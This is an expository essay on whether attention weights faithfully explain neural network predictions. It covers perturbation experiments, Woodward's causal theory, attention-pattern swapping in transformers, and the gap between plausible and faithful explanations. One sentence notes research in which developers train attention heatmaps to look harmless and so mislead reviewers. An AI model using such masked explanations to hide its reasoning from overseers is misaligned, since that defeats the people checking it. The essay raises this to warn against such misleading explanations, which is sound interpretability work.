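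Comparing methods gives stronger evidence, because they all explain the same network's predictions for the same texts. Redundancy can't be the whole reason for attention's low scores, because it would also keep other methods from doing much better. On e-SNLI, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the prediction's probability four times as much as removing the words with the highest attention weights. On FEVER, attention did about as well as chance.

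LIME has an advantage in these tests because it estimates importance by removing words. Gradients lack this advantage but still had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, though their sufficiency was slightly worse on movie reviews and FEVER.

As *Noiser* (2025) objects, these measures count every word above the cut-off equally. A heatmap that gives "loved" a weight of 0.54 and "good" 0.33 gets the same score as one with the two weights swapped, as long as both words are above the cut-off. *Noiser* instead uses softer versions of both measures that Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023. These mask part of each word's vector at random, in proportion to the word's importance.

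### Texts with holes in them

A more serious objection is that deletion produces texts unlike any in the training data. Without its two highlighted words, "loved this movie, good cast" becomes "this movie, cast". If the probability falls, the cause may be the missing praise or the broken sentence. The problem should be worse for sufficiency tests, which often leave only a few isolated words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue for testing explanations on altered texts that resemble the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this into its definition of faithfulness: an explanation must predict the effects of changes to the input that are of a kind included in the model's training. By that standard, deletion tests on ordinary models are invalid.

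The same explanation can pass a faithfulness test when words are deleted and fail when they are replaced. *ICE* (2026) compared deletion with replacement by text retrieved from elsewhere. For GPT-2 on Hindi texts, the faithfulness score rose slightly, from 65.4% with deletion to 68.8% with replacement. For Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, replacement lowered the scores to 35.1% in Hindi and 37.3% in Chinese, and *ICE* called these explanations "anti-faithful". Replacement is not obviously the better procedure, since the new words can influence the output too.

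Another remedy is to retrain the network on texts with the words removed. ROAR, a 2019 method that DeYoung and colleagues contrast with their own, does this. Retraining makes the shortened texts resemble the training data, but it produces a different network. That network may have learned to use "superb" because "great" was missing, so its accuracy shows how well a network can do with the remaining words, not what the original network relied on.

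### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith avoided broken texts by keeping every word and setting attention weights to zero instead. They rescaled the remaining weights because otherwise the average would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. They describe this test as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet, since it concerns only the hidden states and not how the encoder produced them.

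Serrano and Smith trained 24 networks, six for each of four datasets. One dataset contains Yahoo Answers questions on ten topics, and the others contain reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp with five or ten possible ratings. Half the networks attend directly to words. The other half combine words into sentences and then attend to the sentences, and for these they tested only the weights on sentences. Some networks have a recurrent encoder, which reads the whole sequence, some have a convolutional encoder, which mixes each item only with its nearest neighbours, and some have no encoder.

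Serrano and Smith first set only the largest weight to zero. In the recurrent networks that attend to sentences, this changed the decision for about 9% of the Yahoo questions, 14% of the IMDB reviews and 10% of the Amazon and Yelp reviews. The sentence with the largest weight was therefore not necessary for the decision in roughly nine texts in ten. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these networks usually attend over ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that overdetermination is part of the reason, since several sentences of a question about sports may each be enough to identify the topic.

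The largest weight still mattered more than the others. On Yahoo, setting a randomly chosen other weight to zero changed only about 2% of decisions. In the few cases where the random weight had the larger effect on the output, the two weights were usually close in size. But a weight's size was a poor predictor of how much it affected the output. Even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, removing it often had only a slightly larger effect than removing the random one.

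Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights in descending order until the decision changed. Ideally, they would have compared the result with the smallest set of weights whose removal changes the decision, which is close to a cause in Halpern's 2015 sense. Finding that set is impractical, because even 20 sentences have more than a million subsets. So they tried other orders, and whenever one of them changed the decision after fewer removals, they knew that removing weights by size had not produced the smallest set.

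One alternative was a random order. Another ranked the items by gradient, meaning how strongly the network's confidence in its decision responds to a small increase in each weight. A third ranked them by this gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention usually did better than the random order. But in all 16 networks with an encoder, the texts for which the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered those for which it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these networks, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of all texts.

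Part of this gap may arise because attention weights have no sign. The gradient order leaves items that count *against* the decision until last, while the attention order may remove them first. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that someone might want high weights to mark influence towards any class, which their test does not measure. The gradient order had no advantage at the first step. In 14 of the 24 networks, removing its top item changed the decision less often than removing the item with the largest attention weight. Its lead comes from texts where several items must be removed to change the decision.

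No removal order produced short explanations for the recurrent networks that attend to words. Their decisions often changed only after a large share of several hundred items was removed, and in some of the tests the median text lost all or nearly all of its items first. These figures exclude texts for which the decision never changed, even with everything removed. A heatmap with three dark words does not show when a decision would survive removing those three and a hundred others.

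The encoder explains much of why so many items had to be removed before a decision changed. Far fewer removals were enough with a convolutional encoder, and fewer still without an encoder. When a word-level network without an encoder classified Amazon reviews, at most 12.4% of texts had to lose more than half their items before the decision changed, whichever removal order Serrano and Smith used. In networks without an encoder, attention also ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many hidden states.

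An output can therefore be overdetermined by hidden states even if it is not overdetermined by words. Suppose that "waste" is the only negative word in a review and that the LSTM has copied its meaning into a hundred hidden states. Deleting the word removes all the copies and changes the verdict, but setting the weight at "waste" to zero removes only one copy, so the word is necessary even though its weight is not. Conversely, the weight at "was" can be necessary when the word "was" is not, if the network puts nearly all its weight on the hidden state there and that state contains the information about "waste". Serrano and Smith's results are strong evidence about hidden states, but they do not show that the highlighted words were unnecessary.

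### Managing without attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the whole attention component by training networks that give every position the same weight. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
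| AG News (business or world news) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", dropped the last two datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

This is a sensible rule for choosing test cases. If attending to the right words hardly helps with a task, it is unsurprising that one can rearrange the weights, and the result is weak evidence about attention in general. In practice, a developer working on AG News could use the network with equal weights and avoid the risk of misreading a heatmap.

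The verdict does not follow as a claim about explanation. The network with equal weights is a separate network, which learned its hidden states without learned attention weights. Its success does not show that the original network does not use its own weights. The inference repeats the mistake of the but-for test, since Billy's readiness to break the bottle does not show that Suzy's rock missed it.

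Wiegreffe and Pinter's own results for SST also count against the verdict. Attention raised the LSTM's score on SST by only 0.009, so the LSTM could have done nearly as well without it. Yet the simple word-by-word network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with equal weights, so the LSTM had learned something about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not run this test on the news datasets.

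A large loss in F1 also does not show that any particular heatmap is faithful. Attention helps most on Diabetes, but on discharge summaries without the diagnosis, the weights vary greatly between random seeds. Because F1 is calculated over all texts, attention can improve the score even if the exact weights make no difference to many individual outputs.

To find out whether a network needs its learned attention weights for a given text, one has to make those weights equal without retraining the network and see whether the output changes. Jain and Wallace's random shuffling is much closer to this test than the uniform baseline is.

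## Can changing attention weights show what caused an output?

Shuffling a network's attention weights is an intervention, because the researcher sets a quantity inside the network and observes what happens to the output. According to the philosopher James Woodward's influential theory, an explanation has to answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question", and the evidence for it comes from interventions that change one variable without disturbing the other causes of the outcome.

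Explaining why a variable Y has its actual value requires the actual value of another variable X and an at least approximately true generalization about how Y changes with X. The generalization must give the right value of Y for the actual value of X and correctly predict a different value of Y for at least one intervention on X.

The last step of the LSTM classifier provides such a generalization. For the invented text whose three hidden states push the output by 4, 1 and −2, it is

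ŷ = σ(4α₁ + α₂ − 2α₃)

The actual weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a probability of 0.87. Swapping the first and third weights would lower it to 0.52. A reader could not calculate even this change from a heatmap without also knowing the pushes. By Woodward's definition, a heatmap alone is therefore at most part of an explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates interventions with a barometer. The barometer's reading correlates with storms because atmospheric pressure causes both. To find out whether the needle itself causes storms, one has to move it by hand, regardless of the pressure, and see whether the weather changes. Philosophers call an intervention surgical if it can affect the outcome only through the variable being changed. Giving patients a drug is not surgical if the act of giving it makes them feel better, because they may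 then recover even if the drug does nothing.

### The argument that attention cannot explain

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, apply Woodward's theory to the experiments of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith. They divide philosophical theories of explanation into three groups. Logical theories require an explanation to have a certain form, such as a deduction from laws of nature. Causal theories, including Woodward's, require it to trace causes and effects. Functional theories require it to do a job, such as answering someone's question or producing a sense of understanding. Grimsley and colleagues consider the 2019 experiments causal in intent, and argue that they fail:

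1. A causal explanation requires surgical interventions, which hold all other relevant variables fixed.
2. Attention receives the result of a long series of calculations, and nobody can change it surgically.
3. Therefore, no experiment can establish a causal link between attention weights and outputs.
4. Therefore, attention weights cannot causally explain outputs, and NLP researchers should look for non-causal explanations.

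"Why Attention is Not Explanation" (Grimsley et al., 2020) agrees with Jain and Wallace that attention is not explanation, but says this is true "by definition". It rejects their argument from adversarial weights, since a causal relationship can be real even if it is counterintuitive.

Their idea of a surgical intervention is stricter than Woodward's. In their example, variable D can affect variable H only through other variables. Holding those variables fixed would prevent D from affecting H, so they conclude that nobody can explain the relationship surgically. By this reasoning, a light switch could not explain why a lamp is on, because the switch works only through the current in the wire.

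Woodward's conditions avoid this result because they don't require holding fixed the variables that lie between the cause and the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a *total* cause, which may produce its effect by any route, from a *direct* cause, which still has an effect when every other variable is held fixed. The switch is a total cause of the light, and we can show this without holding the current fixed.

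### Was the 2019 experiment surgical?

Jain and Wallace computed the hidden states once, shuffled the attention weights and reran only the final step. They note that the hidden states are "not changed". The table compares this procedure with Woodward's four conditions.

| Condition | Random shuffling |
|---|---|
| The intervention alone fixes the variable, which no longer depends on its usual causes. | Met: the shuffled weights replace the ones that the attention component computed. |
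| The intervention affects the outcome only through this variable. | Met: the weights enter only the weighted average. |
| The intervention does not itself depend on anything that affects the outcome by another route. | Met as far as it matters: chance decides which position gets which weight. |
| Other causes of the outcome keep their values, unless they lie between the variable and the outcome. | Met: the hidden states and the final layer stay the same. |

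Anyone who can run a neural network can read or overwrite every number in it, so changing its attention weights is about as surgical as an experiment can be. This answers Grimsley and colleagues' objection that researchers cannot manipulate or hold constant all the relevant variables. They also object that changing selected weights does not change outputs smoothly, especially in classification. But Woodward's definition does not require smoothness, and in the LSTM classifier the predicted probability, which Jain and Wallace measured, does change smoothly with the weights.

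The search for adversarial attention fits the conditions less well because it uses the hidden states to choose the new weights, like someone checking the air pressure before setting the barometer's needle. The search still shows that alternative weights exist, since the hidden states stay the same when the weights change. But it selects weights because they leave the output unchanged, so it cannot show how much a typical change matters, for which random shuffling is better evidence.

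A single attention weight is harder to isolate because the weights sum to 1. In "loved this movie, good cast", removing the weight on "loved" and rescaling the rest raises the weight on "good" from 0.33 to 0.72. If the output changes, the loss of "loved", the gain for "good", or both could be the cause. Researchers can treat all the weights together as the cause, as shuffling does, or change one score at a time, since scores don't have to sum to 1.

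The experiments also found that when a network had detected diabetes in a discharge summary, shuffling its attention weights usually changed the output a great deal. For Woodward, a variable is a cause if at least one intervention on it changes the outcome. By that standard, the weights were a cause of the output in those cases, which Grimsley and colleagues argue is impossible.

### The complaint about detached weights

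Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace separated the attention weights from the component that computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the network's parts were trained together and depend on one another, so detaching the weights "degrades the model itself". Grimsley and colleagues agree and present this objection as an instance of their own.

The complaint alone does not disqualify the experiment, because an intervention by definition cuts a variable off from its usual causes. In the barometer experiment, the needle must stop responding to the pressure so that its influence can be separated from the pressure's. The hidden states correspond to the pressure, since they affect the output both directly and through the attention weights.

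Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial model is a second trained network. Training it changes the encoder, the attention component and the final layer all at once, so a difference in output could come from any of them. The experiment instead tests whether some network could learn different attention weights and predict equally well.

A stronger version of the complaint is that altering the weights puts the network into a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns of "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive in normal operation but become active under an intervention and influence the output. Some are harmless, but others undermine conclusions about how the network normally works.

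This could happen in the LSTM classifier. Suppose it always gives "the" a weight near 0. The hidden state at "the" then hardly affects any prediction, so training has little direct influence on how strongly that state would change the output if its weight were large. Shuffling the weights may give "the" a large one, and the output then depends on a hidden state that normally has almost no effect. A search for adversarial weights could even exploit this.

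Woodward's theory does not require that the network could reach the altered state. Perhaps no physical process could change the moon's gravitational pull without also affecting the tides in some other way. Woodward still accepts that the moon causes the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull were different. We can likewise use the classifier's formulas to work out its output for any set of weights. Shuffled weights would fail the stricter standard of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, because they were not part of the network's training.

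The complaint therefore casts doubt on what the measured effect shows about how the model normally works, but not on the effect itself. How serious this doubt is depends on the result. If neglected hidden states pushed the output arbitrarily, shuffling the weights should often change the output unpredictably. It usually changed the output very little, which suggests that many of these hidden states push the output about equally. The doubt is more serious for adversarial weights, because the search selected them for their lack of effect.

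### Weights, hidden states and words

Jain and Wallace's experiment supports the claim that, for many texts, the network would have produced nearly the same output from the same hidden states with quite different attention weights. It does not show what would have happened if the review had not contained "waste", because removing that word would have changed the hidden states, and therefore both the weights and the pushes.

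A word can affect the output by changing what the hidden states contain and by changing how much attention weight each one gets. The leave-one-out measure deletes the word and runs the whole network again, so it measures both effects together. Jain and Wallace's gradient measure holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any effect the word has by changing them. Neither measure corresponds to the weight a heatmap shows for the word.

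Grimsley and colleagues are therefore right that attention weights alone cannot causally explain outputs if the explanation is about words. They point out that some of the relevant variables lie outside the attention layer. This is a reason to include those variables in the explanation, but it does not make causal explanation impossible.

Their main reason for turning to non-causal explanations was the impossibility argument, which fails. Such explanations can still be useful for other questions. One kind they recommend explains a fact by mathematics. For example, the layout of Königsberg's bridges explains why nobody can cross each of them exactly once in a single walk. Mathematics also partly explains why adversarial attention is easy to find, since attention averages many numbers into one. That explains a pattern across many networks and texts, but not why a particular network rated a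 particular review as negative.

Grimsley and colleagues also warn against explanations that sound causal but only satisfy their readers. A rejected applicant who acts on such an explanation may change something that makes no difference to the decision. The warning holds even if causal explanation is possible, because a heatmap looks causal whether or not anyone has tested it.

### Moving attention from one run to another

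Researchers who study transformers now test the two routes separately. Each attention head computes a set of weights, called its attention pattern, and turns the hidden state at every position into a list of numbers called a value. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Researchers can therefore combine the pattern from one run with the values from another. This partly addresses the complaint about unreachable states, because a model really computed the pattern, although the combination may still never occur naturally.

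*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) changed attention weights in looped transformers, which pass a text through the same layers several times. Steering these models, which means adjusting their internal state, can greatly improve their answers. To find out whether steering works through attention, the study ran each model on the same input with and without steering and exchanged only the attention patterns between the two runs. A small model called D8L6 had to follow one link, and a language model called Ouro had to follow a chain of eight links.

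| Attention pattern from | Values from | D8L6, accuracy | Ouro, correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsteered run | unsteered run | 39.2% | 0 |
| steered run | unsteered run | 61.6% | 248 |
| unsteered run | steered run | 68.1% | 0 |
| steered run | steered run | 99.7% | 251 |

In Ouro, the attention pattern accounts for almost the entire effect. Swapping only the values produced no correct answers, and neither did using patterns from an unrelated problem or from the wrong loop. In D8L6, the steered pattern accounted for only 37% of the difference between the two runs, so steering must also work through something else. These results are answers to what-if questions about attention, of the kind Grimsley and colleagues considered impossible.

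Such experiments need controls, because moving any large part of a model may change its behaviour. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) exchanged attention patterns between two versions of the same language model, saved at different points, to test whether a difference in their responses to misleading cues would transfer with the patterns. Exchanging the patterns in a group of middle layers gave transfer scores of 0.72 and 0.73 in the model Tulu and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo. Ten control groups of layers scored between −0.29 and 0.14. But two randomly chosen groups in Tulu scored 0.63 to 0.74, about as high as the middle layers, which broke a rule set before the study. Both groups contained layer 17, which was then tested separately. This part of the result is less secure because, according to the paper, the layer's role had been discovered on the same questions.

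In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) make the most complete case for attention as a cause. They gave language models factual questions with four possible answers, once after a neutral sentence and once after a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They selected questions on which the passage changed the model's answer from the correct one to the wrong one. They then replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from the neutral run, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. Most replacements made almost no difference. The largest recovery in Llama 3 came from replacing the output of a single attention head in layer 17.

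Sun and colleagues also tested whether this head works out the answer or copies it. The hidden states at the four options already formed four distinct clusters, and the head passed on the identity of each option almost unchanged. They also tested changing only the attention pattern. They concluded that the passage works mainly by redirecting the head's attention from the right option to the wrong one, which the head then copies. They found the same mechanism in four model families.

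A reader could learn from a heatmap of this head something true and useful about why the model changed its answer. But the evidence for that comes from the experiments, which established three things that users of heatmaps in 2019 assumed: the head affects the answer, its pattern matters, and the hidden state at an option carries the identity of that option.

### Cutting and strengthening connections

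A simpler intervention is attention knockout, which sets the score for a connection between two positions to minus infinity, so that softmax gives it a weight of 0 and rescales the rest. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses knockout to test heads that seem to link a cultural identity with an associated item. Before this test, it calls the heads only "correlational candidates". As a control, it also cuts the link between the same item and an identity not associated with it. If both cuts had the same effect, the head would not be specific to the association.

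Knockout removes only a direct connection. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and stopped the position where the answer appears from attending to the question. Accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532 when the question came after the image, and the cut made no difference when the question came first. The positions between the question and the answer can still attend to the question and pass its information to the answer. The results therefore measure the question's direct effect, and its total effect may be much larger.

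*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out another limit, which is that knockout measures how much worse a model performs without a connection, but not whether the model normally uses it. Other components may also take over when one is disabled, which is overdetermination again. Sun and colleagues mention this as a known problem with such experiments.

Strengthening attention can also have little effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied punctuation marks and function words such as "the" and "of". Replacing these tokens or adding commas had shown that they can affect a model's predictions. Dangal and Shakya then raised the attention scores of all such tokens in every layer and head, so that the tokens received 16–24% more attention. Predictions did not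 improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. They showed signs of getting worse in the larger Llama model, and in a fourth model the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain, not through the attention they receive. Their result shows that more attention to a useful word need not help. The general conclusion goes too far, because raising attention everywhere at once could combine helpful and harmful changes. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, a few heads had nearly all the effect, which an average over all heads would hide. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but they report the lack of improvement at distances of 40 to 90.

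### From a cause to an algorithm

Researchers often want to say which algorithm a network carries out, as well as which patterns affected its answer. *Causal abstraction* makes claims about the algorithm precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can match the network's states with the algorithm's variables so that interventions on both have corresponding effects. Researchers typically test this by running the network on one input, replacing part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input, and checking whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. The proportion of matches is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

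*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this test can be too easy to pass. Information about one variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform the hidden states with an alignment map, which is usually linear. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complex. One assumption is that different inputs always lead to different hidden states. A sufficiently complex map can then identify the input from the hidden state and supply the values that the algorithm needs, even if the network never computed them.

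They confirmed this on language models with random, untrained parameters. These models cannot complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink, but with a complex map the interchange-intervention accuracy still reached 100%. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map does contain information about the network. But there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Requiring linear maps avoids the trivial result, but relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always do this.

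This result does not undermine the finding that steered attention patterns gave Ouro 248 correct answers, because the network itself computes attention weights and exchanging them requires no alignment map. The problem arises when researchers interpret the hidden states. Sun and colleagues use linear methods to identify the options, so that part of their account depends on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question. However, it also predicted the effects of further interventions.

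A heatmap also relies on an alignment map, a very simple one that matches each hidden state with the word at its position. This matching is correct for Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder but often wrong for an LSTM. Changing the attention weights cannot reveal the mistake because the hidden states stay the same.

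## Is it worth anything that people find an explanation convincing?

Swapping attention patterns between two runs can show what a network did, whether or not people find the resulting explanation convincing. But on the weaker definition that Wiegreffe and Pinter defend, an explanation has to be plausible, and only human judges can decide that. They add that neither their results nor Jain and Wallace's invalidate earlier work that aimed at plausible explanations. They are right, since neither paper used human judges, but that doesn't settle what a plausible explanation is useful for if it may be false.

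### Explanations that sound like a player's

Riedl argues that most people who use an AI system want a remedy when something goes wrong, not an inspection of its workings. A literal account of a neural network would rarely help them. Riedl's example is the explanation that, in many trials, an action was the most likely to maximize future reward. That is true of almost everything such a system does, so it doesn't explain why the system chose that action.

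*Automated Rationale Generation* tested the alternative on Frogger, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog across a road and a river. Sixty people explained each move aloud as they played, giving over 2,000 explanations. A network then learned to generate similar explanations from the state of the game and the latest move, for instance that the frog moved up because the path in front was clear.

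Another 128 people watched videos of five moves. Each move came with three explanations: one from the network, one that three researchers had picked as the best human explanation, and one drawn at random from the collection. The participants rated how far each explanation justified the move, sounded human, inspired confidence and helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did". The network's explanations scored well above the random ones and below the best human ones.

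This is good evidence that the network wrote plausible explanations, but no evidence that anyone came to understand an AI system, because human players had made all five moves.

In a second study, 65 people compared two versions of the network, one given only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog and the other given the whole board. By 48 to 15, participants said that the whole-board explanations gave them more confidence in the agent, often because the agent seemed to plan ahead. Yet the researchers had found that an agent trained by trial and error could play well while seeing only a limited window. A whole-board explanation of that agent's moves could describe the agent as planning around logs it had never seen, and people would probably still prefer that explanation.

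Riedl reports that explanations of this kind promote trust, rapport and comfort, but leaves open what happens to trust when they are incorrect. His own argument about remedies suggests an answer, because an operator who is told that a sensor failed, when the real cause was biased training data, will replace the sensor and see the same failure again. To choose the right remedy, the operator needs a simple explanation that is also true, at least about the kind of fault.

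### What Rudin was arguing

Wiegreffe and Pinter cite both Rudin and Riedl for the weaker definition of explanation, though they acknowledge that Rudin considers interpretable models more desirable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, go further and credit Rudin with Riedl's idea that people make up plausible stories afterwards to justify their actions.

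Rudin warns against unfaithful explanations. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten. The user cannot tell which cases are wrong, so Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Rudin recommends interpretable models instead. One of them uses three rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a person will be arrested again. On data from a Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use and that may draw on more than 130 factors.

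Rudin also criticizes heatmaps directly, using a figure with the heatmap for a picture that a network wrongly labelled as a cat. The heatmap shows which parts of the picture the network is using, but not why they led to the label "cat". According to Rudin, papers usually show heatmaps only for correct outputs, which creates false confidence in both the heatmap and the network. When the output is correct, readers can fill in the missing reasoning without noticing.

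### How researchers measure plausibility

The oldest test of an explanation is to look at a few heatmaps and find them reasonable. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* used this test when it showed the weight on "so much fun" in a restaurant review. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls this a common strategy, notes that the examples may be cherry-picked, and reports many warnings against mistaking plausibility for correctness.

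Numerical tests often measure plausibility too. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, a 2023 paper on explainable AI (XAI), cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Plausibility was the property measured most often, in 68 of the 181 papers with at least one numerical test.

The usual procedure compares the words that the explanation highlights, M, with the words that a person marked as important, H:

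plausibility = (number of words in both M and H) / (number of words in M or H)

Suppose a heatmap of "loved this movie, good cast" highlights "loved" and "good", and an annotator marked "loved", "good" and "cast". The score is 2/3. The calculation uses only these two lists of words, so the score would be the same if the network had ignored both highlighted words. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects more generally that such scores test an explanation against prior knowledge, which is independent of the model.

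*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* compares an explanation method to a telescope or an MRI scanner, which should show what is there. Nobody would choose a scanner because its images matched the doctor's expectations. The paper also argues from a causal diagram that, once we have the explanation, its plausibility gives no further information about its faithfulness, because plausibility depends on people and their expectations, while faithfulness depends on the network.

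That argument assumes that the network and people's expectations have no common source, which is doubtful for a network trained on human judgements. A classifier trained on thousands of reviews that people labelled may well rely on the same words that people do. A heatmap that highlights "loved" is then more likely to be true than one that highlights "this", because an accurate network is more likely to use "loved". The difference in likelihood depends on the network, and an experiment on attention shows that it can vary greatly.

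### People preferred it, but was it true?

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, worked with sentences in which one party has an attitude towards another or affects it. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the network has to say whether socialized medicine is good or bad for Medicare. An ordinary LSTM with attention put its weight on "Medicare". Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a second network, here called the guided network, to attend to the words that annotators had marked, such as "hurt". It minimizes

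L = L(prediction) + 0.3 · KL(A ‖ α)

where L(prediction) is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, α is the network's own set of attention weights, and A spreads the weight equally over the marked words.

The guidance made the network more accurate. On the GFBF dataset, which contains sentences like the one about Medicare, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 88.7%. On MPQA, a collection of news texts annotated for opinions, it rose from 62.4% to 68.7%. These figures are for pairs of parties known to have a relation.

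For MPQA, Zhong and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare heatmaps from the two networks, and collected about 700 judgements. The workers found the guided network's heatmap sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the ordinary network's. They judged the guided one better in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one better in 18.0%, and called the rest draws. So the workers found most heatmaps of both kinds plausible, and the guided ones somewhat more so.

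Zhong and colleagues tested whether the attention was faithful by masking each word in turn. They treated the word whose masking lowered the network's confidence most as the most influential. They then found that word's rank by attention weight and added up the weight on all the words ranked above it. A perfect heatmap gives a rank of 1 and a sum of 0, while a random ranking gives a sum of about 0.5.

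| Dataset and network | Average rank of the most influential word | Weight on words ranked above it |
|---|---|---|
| GFBF, ordinary | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| GFBF, guided | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| MPQA, guided | 16.98 | 0.688 |

The GFBF figures are for correct predictions. On that dataset, the ordinary network's attention was worse than chance at locating the most influential word, and guidance almost fixed this. Marking the important words in only 100 sentences produced most of the improvement. On MPQA, the heatmaps that people preferred were still worse than chance.

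Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations caused the difference. Annotators marked fewer than two words per sentence in GFBF, but more than four in MPQA, including words such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". The network may have learned to attend to "over" without using it. The test might also understate how faithful the MPQA attention is, because masking a single word may not change the output if another word is enough to produce it. But this alone seems unlikely to push the result below chance.

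The GFBF result shows that making attention more human-like can also make it more faithful, but the MPQA result shows that it doesn't always. The crowd workers' ratings didn't reveal this problem, and could hardly have done so, because the workers saw sentences and heatmaps but had no access to the network. They also saw only sentences that both networks had classified correctly and with some confidence, so nobody rated a heatmap for a misclassified sentence.

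Nobody was trying to deceive the raters in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* showed that developers can also mislead reviewers deliberately, by making a network's attention look harmless.

### The judge and the punctuation marks

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge finds the explanation convincing and believes it represents the model's reasoning, whereas a judge given only the prediction would at least know that the reasons were missing. If the first judge is wrong, this may be the worst possible case, since the explanation has legal consequences.

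*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which 47 law students considered an unfair model for bail decisions. Explanations that concealed the unfairness increased the students' trust in the model.

An explanation can improve people's decisions without showing what the model relied on, so measuring that improvement doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of an imaginary heatmap that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model when the heatmap looks sensible and distrust it when the heatmap looks odd, so they make better decisions.

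A simple calculation shows how much such a heatmap could help. Suppose that the model is correct with probability a and the user, working alone, with probability h, whether or not the model is right. The user accepts the model's output with probability c when it is correct and w when it is wrong, and otherwise decides alone. Together they are correct with probability

a·c + h·[1 − a·c − (1 − a)·w]

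Take a model that is right 80% of the time and a user who is right 70% of the time.

| Explanations are | c | w | User and model together |
|---|---|---|---|
| always convincing | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| equally convincing for right and wrong outputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| convincing only for right outputs (the punctuation heatmap) | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| more convincing for wrong outputs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |

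If c and w are equal, the result is an average of 0.80 and 0.70, so the pair can never do better than the model alone. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* proves a theorem to this effect. Making every explanation as convincing as possible is therefore a poor aim, because it raises w along with c. At best, users end up accepting every output, which they could have done without explanations. The paper recommends making explanations more plausible when the output is correct than when it is wrong.

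The punctuation heatmap meets that recommendation perfectly, which is why the paper's analysis assumes from the start that explanations are reasonably faithful. Without this assumption, the best explanation would indicate only whether to trust the output. A confidence score can do that without any false claims about words.

### Does an explanation have to be plausible to be understood?

Some researchers defend plausibility as a condition of understanding. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it necessary for every purpose of explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) gives an argument:

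1. An explanation is useful only if people can understand it.
2. People can make sense of an explanation only if it is plausible.
3. Therefore, an explanation is useful only if it is plausible.

The first premise is hard to deny. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found that users could not understand technical explanations even when the explanations were correct. The users, who worked in care, wanted concrete examples and explanations that related to their own work. The paper accepts losing some algorithmic detail to meet those needs, though one of the AI experts it consulted warned that in medicine a false explanation may be the more fatal choice.

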